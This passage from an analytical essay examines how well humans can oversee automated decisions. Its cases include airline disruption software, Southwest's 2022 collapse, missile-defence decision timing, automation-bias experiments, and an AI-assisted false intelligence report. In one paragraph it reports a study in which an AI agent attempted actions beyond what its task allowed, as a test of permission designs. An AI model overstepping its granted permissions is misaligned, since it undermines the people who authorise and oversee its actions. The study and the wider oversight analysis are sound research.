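| Aircraft cost | 2,081 | 1,967 | 1,814 |
| Crew cost | 2,158 | 1,854 | 1,825 |
| Passenger cost | Not given | 2,825 | 1,535 |

The paper's text reports a 27% cut in aircraft costs compared with TAP's staff, but its table shows a fall from 2,081 to 1,814, which is about 13%. The 15% cut reported for crew costs is correct. The reported combined saving of 21% is apparently the average of 27% and 15%, but the figures in the table give about 14%.

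Even the corrected figures may overstate the software's performance, because they compare simulated plans with real outcomes. TAP's flights were 36 minutes late on average, compared with the 25 minutes expected at the start. The staff's decisions may have added to the delays, but so may later problems that could not happen in the simulation, such as a reserve pilot getting stuck in traffic.

Comparing the two automated methods with each other is fairer, since both were simulations. They had the same aircraft delay, so negotiation cannot explain why both did so much better than the staff on that measure. Negotiation did improve the treatment of passengers, whom the sequential method considers last. It cut their costs by 46% and nearly halved their trip time.

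Castro and colleagues suggest that TAP might save around €7.3 million a year, but they calculate this from the improvement over the sequential program, not over TAP's staff. They warn that one month of data is too little to generalise from. The test also gives no evidence on whether a supervisor's feedback, the part of the design that most involves the human, improves later plans.

The lead designer, António Castro, also had a stake in the outcome. He had worked for TAP since 1990 and had co-founded a start-up based on the research, according to a profile (Aeriaa, 2015).

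### Seventeen minutes in Delft

Outside researchers at Delft University of Technology later evaluated the system, using some timings supplied by its developer. Their paper, *Evaluation of a Multi-Agent System approach to airline disruption management* (Bouarfa, Müller and Blom, 2018), uses a single difficult scenario. An engineer in Paris finds a leaking hydraulic pump on a long-haul aircraft that is about to carry 420 passengers. The repair will take at least three hours, and the crew could not then complete the flight within its legal duty time. There is no spare aircraft, and the airline's flight from London has only five empty seats.

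The Delft team compared MASDIMA with four human procedures from an earlier simulation, Bouarfa, Blom and Curran's *Agent-based modeling and simulation of coordination by airline operations control* (2016). Three represented current practice at increasing levels of skill and took 26, 30 and 33 minutes. The first two ended in a cancellation and a 24-hour delay for passengers, and the third in a diversion and an eight-hour delay. The fourth came from a psychological theory of teamwork, in which people commit to a shared goal, keep their actions predictable and correct misunderstandings. It took 20 minutes and delayed the flight by three hours.

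MASDIMA also kept the delay to three hours, and took 17 minutes. The airline's operating costs were €326,000 with either MASDIMA or the teamwork procedure, and neither led to passenger compensation, whereas the cancellations added €168,000 in compensation. In this scenario, better teamwork matched the software on delay and cost and took three minutes longer, which is a strong argument for training people to coordinate before replacing them.

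MASDIMA may not have found the ideal plan. The paper reports that an expert panel wanted to fly a reserve crew to Mumbai to take over there, while MASDIMA used the crew of an inbound flight. The evaluation nevertheless credits MASDIMA with the best known solution.

People account for most of the 17 minutes:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Engineer tells the station supervisor about the leak | 3.5 |
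| Station supervisor enters it in the aircraft movement system | 4.5 |
| Dispatcher reads the entry and decides to pass it on | 2.5 |
| Dispatcher enters it in MASDIMA's database | 4.5 |
| MASDIMA finds a plan | 1 |
| Human supervisor approves it | 0.5 |
| MASDIMA changes the schedule | 0.5 |

The half-minute for approval is an assumption, and an optimistic one for a plan that affects 420 passengers, a replacement crew and the aircraft's next flights. If a supervisor spent four minutes checking the plan, the total would be 20.5 minutes, longer than the best human team took. The software's speed advantage therefore depends on the supervisor checking the plan only briefly.

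A better way to save time would be to let MASDIMA read the aircraft movement system directly. The dispatcher spends seven minutes noticing an entry in one database and copying it into another. Without that step, the total would fall to ten minutes, and the supervisor could spend several minutes on the plan and still finish before the human team.

### What the remaining staff would have to do

Bouarfa and colleagues also interviewed an expert from a major European airline about how the work would change. MASDIMA replaces the aircraft, crew and passenger teams, leaving the supervisor, maintenance services and flight dispatch. LIACC's *Masdima*, the project page of the Porto laboratory that developed the system, presents this as an advantage because the airline saves money on the control centre as well as on disruptions.

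But the teams do more than find solutions. They also have to phone reserve crew members, persuade others who are not on standby to come in, and deal with passengers who complain about their new itineraries. In Delft's analysis, these jobs fall to the people who remain, mostly the supervisor. During a bad disruption, she would have to approve plans between phone calls.

The supervisor would also lose colleagues with relevant experience. Airline staff sometimes avoid a disruption by bypassing standard procedures, or get passengers part of the way when no flight reaches their destination. For example, someone stuck in Amsterdam might fly to Houston and continue to New York by other transport. MASDIMA does not look for plans like that. It also does not consider whether a route matters to the airline's strategy, or whether a flight would enter a politically disputed area. Nobody in a present-day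 centre is explicitly assigned these last two checks, so they are easy to forget when designing a replacement.

Bouarfa and colleagues expect the supervisor to need the combined experience of the three lost teams. They do not discuss how future supervisors would get that experience. If supervisors learn their judgement by working in those teams, an airline that abolishes the teams will eventually run out of people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. A supervisor's approval would still be a legal or organisational requirement, but it would add little.

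These warnings come from one interview, and Bouarfa and colleagues studied only one scenario and accept that their list of tasks is incomplete. Still, the warnings seem more likely to generalise than the three-minute advantage, because they follow from which jobs the software does and doesn't take over.

### Cost decisions and safety decisions

None of the six measures in MASDIMA's formula covers safety. This is sensible, because if safety were part of the weighted sum, a large enough saving could make up for a small extra risk of an accident. Safety instead limits which plans are acceptable. For example, a crew must stay within its duty hours, however much money a longer day would save.

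People outside the negotiation make most of the safety decisions. Maintenance staff decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Under the American release rules, either the captain or the dispatcher can refuse one leg of a plan that the supervisor has approved, and the agents must then start again. When only seconds remain to prevent an accident, as before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, decisions are made in cockpits and air traffic control rooms, not in an airline's office.

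The separation is not perfect. Delft's expert pointed out that some flights are on the border between needing two pilots and three, depending on the weather at the destination. Dispatchers currently judge how many are needed. The crew agent counts a third pilot as an extra cost, but a third pilot also protects against fatigue. The formula also ignores spare time, so a plan that keeps a crew five minutes within its legal limit scores the same as one that leaves two hours, if the costs and delays are equal.

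The extra work of using MASDIMA could also weaken a safety check, even though the system is meant to save money and makes no safety decisions itself. Dispatchers have to type in disruptions and weather information, and Bouarfa and colleagues warn that this may interfere with the dispatchers' monitoring of flights.

Safety checks also take time, during which a plan can go out of date. Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) describes controllers who find a replacement for a late aircraft. Crew control must check that the proposed crew is qualified and within its limits, while dispatch assesses the flight with the new aircraft. If the crew cannot operate the flight, the controllers must reconsider the aircraft. If conditions change in the meantime, everyone must check again. An investigator would therefore need to know which version of the plan each person had approved.

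### Why the designers kept a supervisor

The designers divide the work this way for mostly practical reasons. Castro and Oliveira (2011), in *Airline Operations Control*, give the most repetitive roles to agents and keep human experts in the system. In the 2012 paper, the software uses the supervisor's feedback to adapt to the airline's preferences. The publisher's description of *A New Approach for Disruption Management in Airline Operations Control*, a 2014 book on MASDIMA, lists the human in the loop among the features that make the system suitable for real use.

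*Enabling Integration and Interaction for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Airline Disruption Management* (2022) presents a multi-agent system meant to help specialists who cannot process all the information they need. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) offers a mathematical solver for disruptions, reviews earlier work, and treats human involvement as a matter of explainability. That makes sense, because a supervisor who cannot understand a plan can only accept or reject it on instinct.

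These are reasons to expect better or more acceptable plans, not reasons to have someone accountable for them. Perhaps the designers didn't need to argue for that, because airlines already have such a person. Bouarfa and colleagues note that the operations supervisor is ultimately responsible for the control centre and so has the authority to change the schedule. She remains accountable under MASDIMA, although it changes nearly everything she bases her decisions on.

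### Southwest in December 2022

One person can carefully consider each of twenty disruptions in a month. In late December 2022, a severe winter storm caused far more disruptions than that at Southwest Airlines. Its US competitors recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers over the holidays.

The storm left crews and aircraft in the wrong cities. Southwest's crew-scheduling software, SkySolver, was designed to fix problems with upcoming flights. As cancellations accumulated, it fell so far behind that many of the problems it was working on were already in the past. Schedulers then tried to match crews to aircraft by hand, while pilots and flight attendants waited on the phone, sometimes for hours, to report where they were. The chief operating officer told employees that the schedulers had come close to finishing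 several times, but each time another disruption undid their work. Southwest eventually cut its schedule to about a third of normal for several days to get crews back in place.

An approval step would not have helped much. One supervisor would need about 141 hours, or nearly six days of continuous work, to approve a separate decision for each of 16,900 flights, even at Delft's optimistic figure of half a minute per decision. A real system would group many flights into one plan, but the supervisor would then have to judge a plan far too large to check in detail. Managers ended the crisis by choosing to fly much less, which reduced the number of problems to something that people and software could handle. Software that only repairs individual disruptions might never propose this.

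The collapse also had causes that predated the storm. The pilots' union said it had warned for years that the scheduling technology was inadequate. If so, the most important human decisions were about which technology to buy and when to upgrade it, and the schedulers on duty that week could not have reversed them.

In December 2023, the US Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million civil penalty on Southwest, its largest ever for breaking consumer-protection rules. Only $35 million was a cash fine. The rest was credit for compensating passengers, including vouchers for future delays. The department penalised Southwest for poor customer assistance, failure to tell passengers promptly about cancellations, and late refunds. It did not decide whether anyone had made a bad recovery decision. In December 2025, the department waived the last $11 million of the fine, citing the airline's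 better punctuality and its investment in its operations.

*How Southwest Airlines is using technology, data and AI to strengthen CX* (Falconer, 2026) covers a talk in which the airline's chief information officer described how data, AI and tools for employees could improve reliability. Southwest is still working on this technology.

### What airlines use now

Recovery software is in regular use, though most of the information about it comes from its suppliers. In CAPA's *Major US airlines use our network recovery solver software* (2026), a GE Aerospace data scientist said in July 2026 that three unnamed major US airlines used the company's software to recover from large disruptions. The software combines data on crews, flights and hotels to help airlines replan. SkySolver also came from General Electric, so the company has had reason to learn from the events of 2022.

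Airways Magazine reports that SITA, an aviation technology company, agreed in October 2026 to buy Flightscape, a supplier of software for flight planning, crew management and operations control, for $500 million. One company could then connect the information that crew controllers, dispatchers and airports each use. This should reduce the copying that took up so much time in Delft's scenario, but it could also spread a wrong entry to all of them at once.

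PYMNTS's *AI Helped British Airways Reach Its Best On-Time Performance* (2026) reports that 86% of the airline's Heathrow flights left on time in the first quarter of 2025, its best result on record. One of its tools uses passengers' connections to assign each arriving aircraft the parking stand that minimises missed flights. The chief executive called the technology game-changing, but the airline had also hired 600 more staff at Heathrow as part of the same £100 million programme, so the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from software. Choosing a stand is a good candidate for automation because a mistake does little harm and staff can often correct it.

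In *AI Takes Flight*, a 2026 talk for the airline association IATA, Macaulay says that 63% of airlines use AI in core operations. This could include anything from predicting a part's failure to replanning a whole day's flights, so the figure does not show how much authority the software has. After a ground stop in November 2026 raised worries about AI, WSOC TV's *Expert shuts down concerns about airports using AI following recent airline issues* (2026) reported that AI had nothing to do with the stop and was mainly a planning tool, with no direct control over aircraft.

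#### Language-model agents

The newest systems use large language models, which can read messages and procedures written in ordinary language. CAPA's *AI* describes airlines as moving quickly from impressive demonstrations towards agents that act, including in disruption handling. Research is less advanced, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such assistants as "being proposed" for flight operations. In one experiment it covers, a language model decided the landing order of aircraft and reduced both conflicts and total delay. In another, a model planned routes around dangerous winds.

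*ALAS* (2025) is closer to MASDIMA, with several language-model agents that carry out a plan and repair it when something goes wrong. Each agent has a partner that takes over after a disruption. The partners first try small local repairs, such as changing the order of waiting tasks, and give up reordering if the drawbacks would outweigh the gains. If they find no worthwhile repair, execution stops. A person could be called at that point, but the agents' coordinator is another language model. One of the test problems is urban ride-sharing, which has no equivalent of a legally required flight release.

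An AI agent had a more modest role in a trial at Incheon Airport in South Korea. According to ATC News' *Incheon Airport’s Integrated Airport Operations Center cuts weather warning response time* (2026), the agent read weather warnings and news alongside the airport's own procedures, proposed the next steps and drafted messages to alert the right staff. Over six months, duty officers responded to weather warnings up to 65% faster. That figure comes from the airport and its supplier, SITA, and doesn't measure whether the responses were correct. The officers kept their role while the agent did the reading and writing, whereas MASDIMA would remove whole teams.

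This may be the most promising use for language models in an airline's control centre too. In the Delft case, people spent most of the 17 minutes telling one another about a leaking pump and typing it into databases. A language model could do much of that from the engineer's first report, which would also free dispatchers to watch their flights. But the model might misread the report, for example by recording a three-hour repair as a 30-minute one. MASDIMA's agents would then negotiate a reasonable plan for the wrong problem. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would need to see the engineer's original words next to the plan and have more than half a minute to read them.

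## How well can people check machine decisions when time is short?

An airline supervisor who wants longer to read an engineer's report can usually delay the departure. During a missile attack, a naval officer's time depends on how far away the ship's radar can detect the missile and how fast it flies, and she can change neither. The illustrative calculations below use round numbers and do not describe any real ship or weapon.

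### How long an officer has

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 30 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (5.48 + 2.24), or about 32 kilometres.

Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile when it is still 5 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes about 89 seconds to get from the horizon to that point. An interceptor averaging 900 metres a second needs nearly 6 seconds to reach it, and forming a track and launching take another 15. The crew therefore has about 69 seconds to decide, or 9 seconds if the missile flies at 900 metres a second.

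A cautious commander would also want time for a second shot. Suppose the crew needs 10 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and launch another. The first interceptor must then meet the missile farther out, so the officer has to decide sooner.

| Speed of the attacker | Time from horizon to 5 km | Time to decide, one shot | Time to decide, with a second shot in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
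| 50 m/s (a slow drone) | 536 s | 515 s | 499 s |
| 300 m/s | 89 s | 69 s | 48 s |
| 900 m/s | 30 s | 9 s | None |

Even if the officer instantly approves the first shot at the fastest missile, there is no time for a second. She has more than eight minutes to decide about the drone, which is enough to call another ship or send someone to look.

These times depend largely on earlier choices about equipment. A mast 10 metres higher would add about 12 seconds against the slower missile and 4 against the faster one. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect either missile from about 235 kilometres away, giving the officer about 12 minutes against the slower one. A navy that wants a person to consider every shot therefore has to pay for sensors with enough range, and the officer on watch has no say in that decision.

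### When several decisions arrive

An officer under attack rarely has only one track to think about. Suppose decisions arise at random, every 20 seconds on average, and she takes 15 seconds on average over each. The times she takes are exponentially distributed, meaning that most are short and a few are very long. She is busy three-quarters of the time, which sounds manageable. But queueing theory gives the average delay between a decision arising and her making it as

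1 ÷ (1/15 − 1/20) = 60 seconds

She spends only 15 of those seconds on the decision itself, which waits behind earlier ones for the other 45. The chance that a decision takes more than *t* seconds, including the wait, is e^(−t/60). About 32% of decisions therefore take longer than the 69 seconds available for the slower missile, and about 86% take longer than the 9 seconds available for the faster one.

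The result is very sensitive to how long she takes:

| Average time per decision | Average delay | Share of decisions later than 69 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 s | Almost none |
| 12 s | 30 s | 10% |
| 15 s | 60 s | 32% |
| 18 s | 180 s | 68% |

Spending three more seconds on each decision triples the average delay. Requiring a busy officer to check more thoroughly may therefore improve the decisions she makes in time but make most decisions late. Giving her a third fewer decisions, so that one arises every 30 seconds, halves the delay without rushing her. The Dutch adaptive system's workload trigger was meant to provide this kind of relief.

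The top row of the table describes rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest kind, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to review. Rubber-stamping is tempting because an officer who approves everything after two seconds has no queue, and the log shows that a named person approved every action on time.

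This model assumes that one officer handles decisions in the order they arise, and that the attack lasts long enough for the delays to stabilize. Real crews share the work and handle urgent tracks first, so they should do better on the tracks that matter most. But attackers try to make missiles arrive together. If five arrive at once and each needs 15 seconds of one officer's attention, she finishes the fifth after 75 seconds, too late even for the slower missile.

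The same formula applies to an airline. If a supervisor spends four minutes on each recovery plan, the average delay is just over five minutes when a disruption occurs every 16 minutes, but rises to 20 minutes when one occurs every five. If disruptions occur every four minutes or faster, the backlog keeps growing, which is roughly what happened to Southwest's schedulers.

### Experienced crews in a simulator

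Arithmetic can show how much time people have to check a decision, but not how they use it. The US Navy began studying how people use that time after one of its cruisers, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), tested officers in simulated combat information centres.

Officers mostly decided by recognition. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that 87% of the information exchanges used to assess a situation involved matching it to something the officers had seen before, while 12% involved working out a new explanation. Of the actions commanders chose, 94% were tactics they recognised as fitting the rules of engagement. Recognition is fast, and it works well as long as the situation really is familiar.

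The mistakes were often simple. Under pressure, people confused track 7003 with track 7033, attached an event to the wrong track, or remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing. Some judged early on that a track was a threat and kept that view whatever they learned later. An approval step doesn't correct errors like these, because an officer who has the wrong track in mind can approve a shot with complete confidence.

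The researchers responded by building a display instead of automating the decision. It drew each track's past height and distance as a picture, so that nobody had to remember whether it was climbing, and showed which planned responses were due and when. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to accept to believe it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, and a friendly pilot could go and check whether it did.

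Eight expert teams then worked through four scenarios, two with an early version of the display and two without it. Each scenario presented many tracks in a short time, and a good number of them were ambiguous. With the display, the commanding officers and tactical action officers identified significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through the scenarios. By the end, they identified about as many without it, probably because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They didn't issue more warnings to other aircraft or point fire-control radars at more of them, which suggests the display had not simply made them more aggressive.

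They also spent less time reading data to one another. The reduction was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But the test behind that figure seems to treat 16 pairs of runs as independent, although they came from only eight teams, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The experiment gives good evidence that a better display can help experienced officers notice threats sooner, which in effect gives them more time. The evidence on mistaken shots is much weaker because it rests on the officers' opinions. They rated the panel of evidence and assumptions highly as a way to avoid hitting friendly or neutral craft, but found it most helpful when they had time to use it.

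Rules of engagement sometimes shorten the time available for a decision. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes rules that required a crew to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own territorial airspace before warning it. In narrow waters such as the Persian Gulf, the aircraft could often fire at the ship before leaving that airspace. Less experienced students frequently mishandled this situation. The rule was meant to prevent hasty decisions, but it leaves an officer less time to act, and a faster computer would not restore that time.

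### How often people follow bad advice

The classic experiments on automation bias gave people an aid that was usually right and recorded what they did when it was wrong. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to do a simulated flying task, some with an automated monitor and some without. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always correct.

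In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' earlier experiment on accountability, professional pilots also shut down an engine after receiving a false message that it was on fire. Most of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never been there. This complicates accident investigations, because an operator may sincerely testify that she checked the machine's advice against other evidence when there was none.

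The 65% figure does not apply to every profession. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their own work found much weaker bias or none. The survey suggests that online workers had little reason to check the advice because they earn more by finishing quickly. An officer whose ship is in danger has a strong reason to check the advice but may not have time to do it.

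Military decisions have had less study. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If the same pattern holds for military crews, a short introductory course on AI might make them worse at checking its advice. However, the study compared different people at one time, so it does not show that teaching someone about AI would have this effect.

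*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a later experiment with a similar task, compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public. After five practice rounds without time pressure, participants classify aircraft in ten scenarios, and the experimenters record their decisions before and after they receive advice. The advice may be right or wrong, and participants believe it comes from either an AI or a human analyst. They also learn that the adviser has either been tested extensively or is still in training.

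This design separates deference to machines from deference to advice in general, which the older experiments did not distinguish. If people follow a wrong answer from a human analyst as often as one from an AI, they are deferring to advice in general, and replacing the software with another officer would not fix that. An officer on watch relies on both kinds of adviser, and usually on their reputations too, because she can't test either of them during an attack.

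### What a time limit adds

Some of the most direct evidence on time pressure comes from doctors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examines how pathologists use AI advice with and without a countdown. In an earlier paper by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), which appears to report the same experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with the AI's estimate.

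The researchers measured reliance on the AI by "weight on advice", which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. For example, a pathologist who first says 30%, sees the AI's estimate of 50% and settles on 45% has a weight of 0.75. This weight was significantly higher under time pressure.

The extra reliance both helped and hurt the pathologists' performance. Without AI, their performance fell sharply when they had to hurry, and AI help reduced that fall. But when they followed wrong advice, time pressure made the results worse than hurrying alone would explain. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists dropped an initially correct judgement after bad advice in about 7% of cases, and that time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that automation bias was not the main bias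 involved.

A rate of 7% is much lower than the students' 65%, although the two figures measure different things. The 7% also comes from a situation that favours the human, since every expert had made an independent estimate before seeing the AI's. An officer who first learns about a track when the software labels it hostile can't do that. *Stuck on Suggestions* adds that a countdown may not reproduce the pressure on hospital doctors, who usually hurry because they have too many cases. An officer with a queue of tracks is under the same kind of pressure.

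For ship defence, these results support giving hurried officers good software, but not relying on them to catch its mistakes. The outcome depends more on the software being right when officers have less time.

### Approval or veto?

If an officer is often late, the choice between requiring her approval and giving her a veto depends on how much worse a wrong shot is than a correct shot that never happens. Suppose that 95 of every 100 recommendations to fire are right and 5 are wrong, and that she responds too late to 32% of each kind. Her lateness blocks about 30 correct shots and 1.6 wrong ones if the system needs her approval to fire, but all of those shots go ahead if it fires unless she vetoes. Approval is then better only if a wrong shot is more than 19 times as bad as a correct shot that never happens, because her lateness blocks 19 correct shots for each wrong one.

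How often she is late does not change that threshold, as long as lateness affects right and wrong recommendations equally, but it does make the choice of default matter more. The better default depends on the share of recommendations that are right, which can change overnight with the surroundings even if the software stays the same. In a peaceful strait with 10,000 harmless tracks and one missile, software that wrongly flags one harmless track in a thousand will produce ten bad recommendations for one good one. Approval is then the better default unless a missed missile is more than ten times as bad as a wrong shot. This is a decent argument for letting crews switch between the two arrangements, and for requiring a deliberate decision each time they do.

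Few experiments directly compare approval with veto. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 people supervise one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft, with a decision aid that was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Having people approve the software's proposals had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and letting the software act unless they vetoed it. The study was small and the aircraft were only searching for targets, so it is weak evidence about missile defence, but it suggests that moving a person from approval to veto can worsen performance.

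*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving an AI agent's actions at run time with writing rules in advance about what it can do. The agent attempted seven actions beyond what its task allowed. When asked for approval at run time, participants approved 96 of 238 such actions (40%). In a second condition with more automation, participants approved 46%. Other participants wrote rules in advance. In the first sample of 94 people, these rules and the remaining prompts blocked about 35% of the overreaching actions, 25 percentage points less than run-time approval did.

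Writing rules beforehand did little to help the agent do its required actions either, as completion was less than four points higher. The group that wrote rules had only 16 people in this sample, and the confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 10 to 40 points. Participants in that group also approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that still required a prompt under their rules. Because these were only the actions their own rules had left open, the study rightly avoids concluding that writing rules made people careless about prompts.

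Advance authorisation is attractive for ship defence because it gives people time to think. These participants had that time and still wrote rules that failed to prevent most of the harm. Naval crews should do better, since they have training and colleagues to review their settings, but having time to think does not guarantee that the conditions they set will be sensible.

The participants in such experiments also have conflicting roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that an agent that asks its user for approval makes the user an overseer as well. The person checking the agent is then the same person who wants the job finished. A naval officer has a similar conflict, because she is aboard the ship she may be too quick to defend.

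### Judging first, and other remedies

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people who had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some answered first and then saw the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did, but they did not eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

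An airline could easily use the first design by having a supervisor write down which flights she would protect before she opens MASDIMA's plan. In ship defence, the extra step takes time from other waiting decisions. If forming a first judgement and comparing it with the machine's takes an average of 20 seconds, and a new decision arises every 20 seconds, the officer falls further and further behind. The 30-second wait would use up nearly half the time she has for a single slow missile. The Dutch design, with its two separate assessments, may work better because she forms her own judgement as part of her normal work.

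Any such screen also has limits. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shift a person's attention and confidence even when that person remains responsible for the final decision. For example, a combat system that puts one track at the top of the list influences the officer before she forms her own opinion.

#### Explanations

Explanations help when they make a machine's answer much easier to check. In five experiments with 731 people in total, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended to accept the answer anyway.

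This may be why the TADMUS officers liked the pictures of a track's height and distance and found the list of text alerts harder to use. An officer can see at a glance that an aircraft is climbing, but she can't quickly check a paragraph explaining why an algorithm gave it a threat score of 0.83, so the paragraph is more likely to reassure her than to inform her.

More evidence doesn't necessarily help either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. None of the methods tested had an overall advantage. In the first study, showing arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, which supports the TADMUS panel of evidence for and against. In the second, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong. They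 had enough time to find contrary evidence but seem to have found mostly support.

#### Training

Training works best when it includes the machine's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated process-control system in which a decision aid diagnosed faults. Of the 24 participants, those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though they still did not check everything they should have. Including failures in training costs little, but crews who practise only with software that never fails miss the benefit.

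TADMUS combined training with its display. The full set of courses would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so Johnston and colleagues cut it to five and a half. Students learned about decision-making and teamwork, then ran scenarios with the display and replayed the difficult moments, pausing to discuss what they might do next time. The replay would also be useful for accountability, because a crew could compare how a situation looks once they know the answer with how it looked at the time.

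The planned experiment was to compare eight six-person teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. This design cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the display, although five earlier teams had used the display without the training. A navy deciding whether to spend money on displays or training would want to know the two effects separately.

Few studies have tested these remedies under time pressure. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and that people who tended to over-rely on AI used it differently from others. A remedy that works for unhurried volunteers may therefore fail on a warship, or work for one officer but not another. The safest remedies are probably those that take no time during the event, such as clearer displays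 and training that includes bad advice.

### The report about a Chinese ship

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI in targeting. Two days after the hearing, CNN published an account of a near miss in which people had made every formal decision.

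Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces planned to intercept the ship. According to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

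Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. They called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The account relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

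The analyst used AI twice, according to CNN's account as relayed in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). The analyst first had a chatbot combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's manifest, then used AI to turn the findings into a report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

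Combining the sources this way may have made the mistake harder to spot. Intelligence staff normally trust a claim more when separate sources support it. If a chatbot merges an intercept with public information and misreads the cargo, a reader may think that two sources agree when both references depend on the same error. One expert Feng quotes recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources, but that works only if the reader can see each source separately.

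Human review failed at first and then succeeded. The analyst was closest to the chatbot and best placed to catch the error, but missed it. The people who planned the interception then worked from a finished report, and its AI origins seem to have come to light only when somebody went looking. Human review was still useful, since a fully automatic process would have had no late check at all. But aircraft were already in the air when someone made that check, so it was a narrow escape. The military may have no safeguard at all if the check happened only because one official was suspicious, and even if a standing rule required it, it came far too late.

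Labeling the AI-written passages and linking to the original manifest would have taken the analyst a minute or two, and the first reader could then have checked the report against the manifest, as the last readers did. Preparing to board a ship takes long enough that officials could still go back to the evidence behind the report. An officer with 69 seconds to decide about a missile would probably have had to act on the report without checking it.

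## What happened when crews had minutes or seconds, and who was held to account?

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible air threat. The ship's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout.

### Vincennes, 1988

The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners shared the airport with the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. An operator in the cruiser's combat information centre queried the new track and reported a code that the crew associated with F-14s. The ship's recordings show no such code from the airliner. His equipment was most likely still set to the airfield and picked up a military aircraft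 on the ground.

After that, most of the team believed the track was a fighter. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him. The ship sent repeated warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner cannot receive. Shortly before the launch, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up. According to the Aegis recordings, it was climbing steadily and had reached about 12,000 feet.

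Nobody has fully explained the false reports of a descent. The Navy's inquiry attributed them to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Another explanation is that the combat system had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number now belonged to a distant military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read out the military aircraft's data. Either mistake was easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude. Someone had to read it from a small display and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

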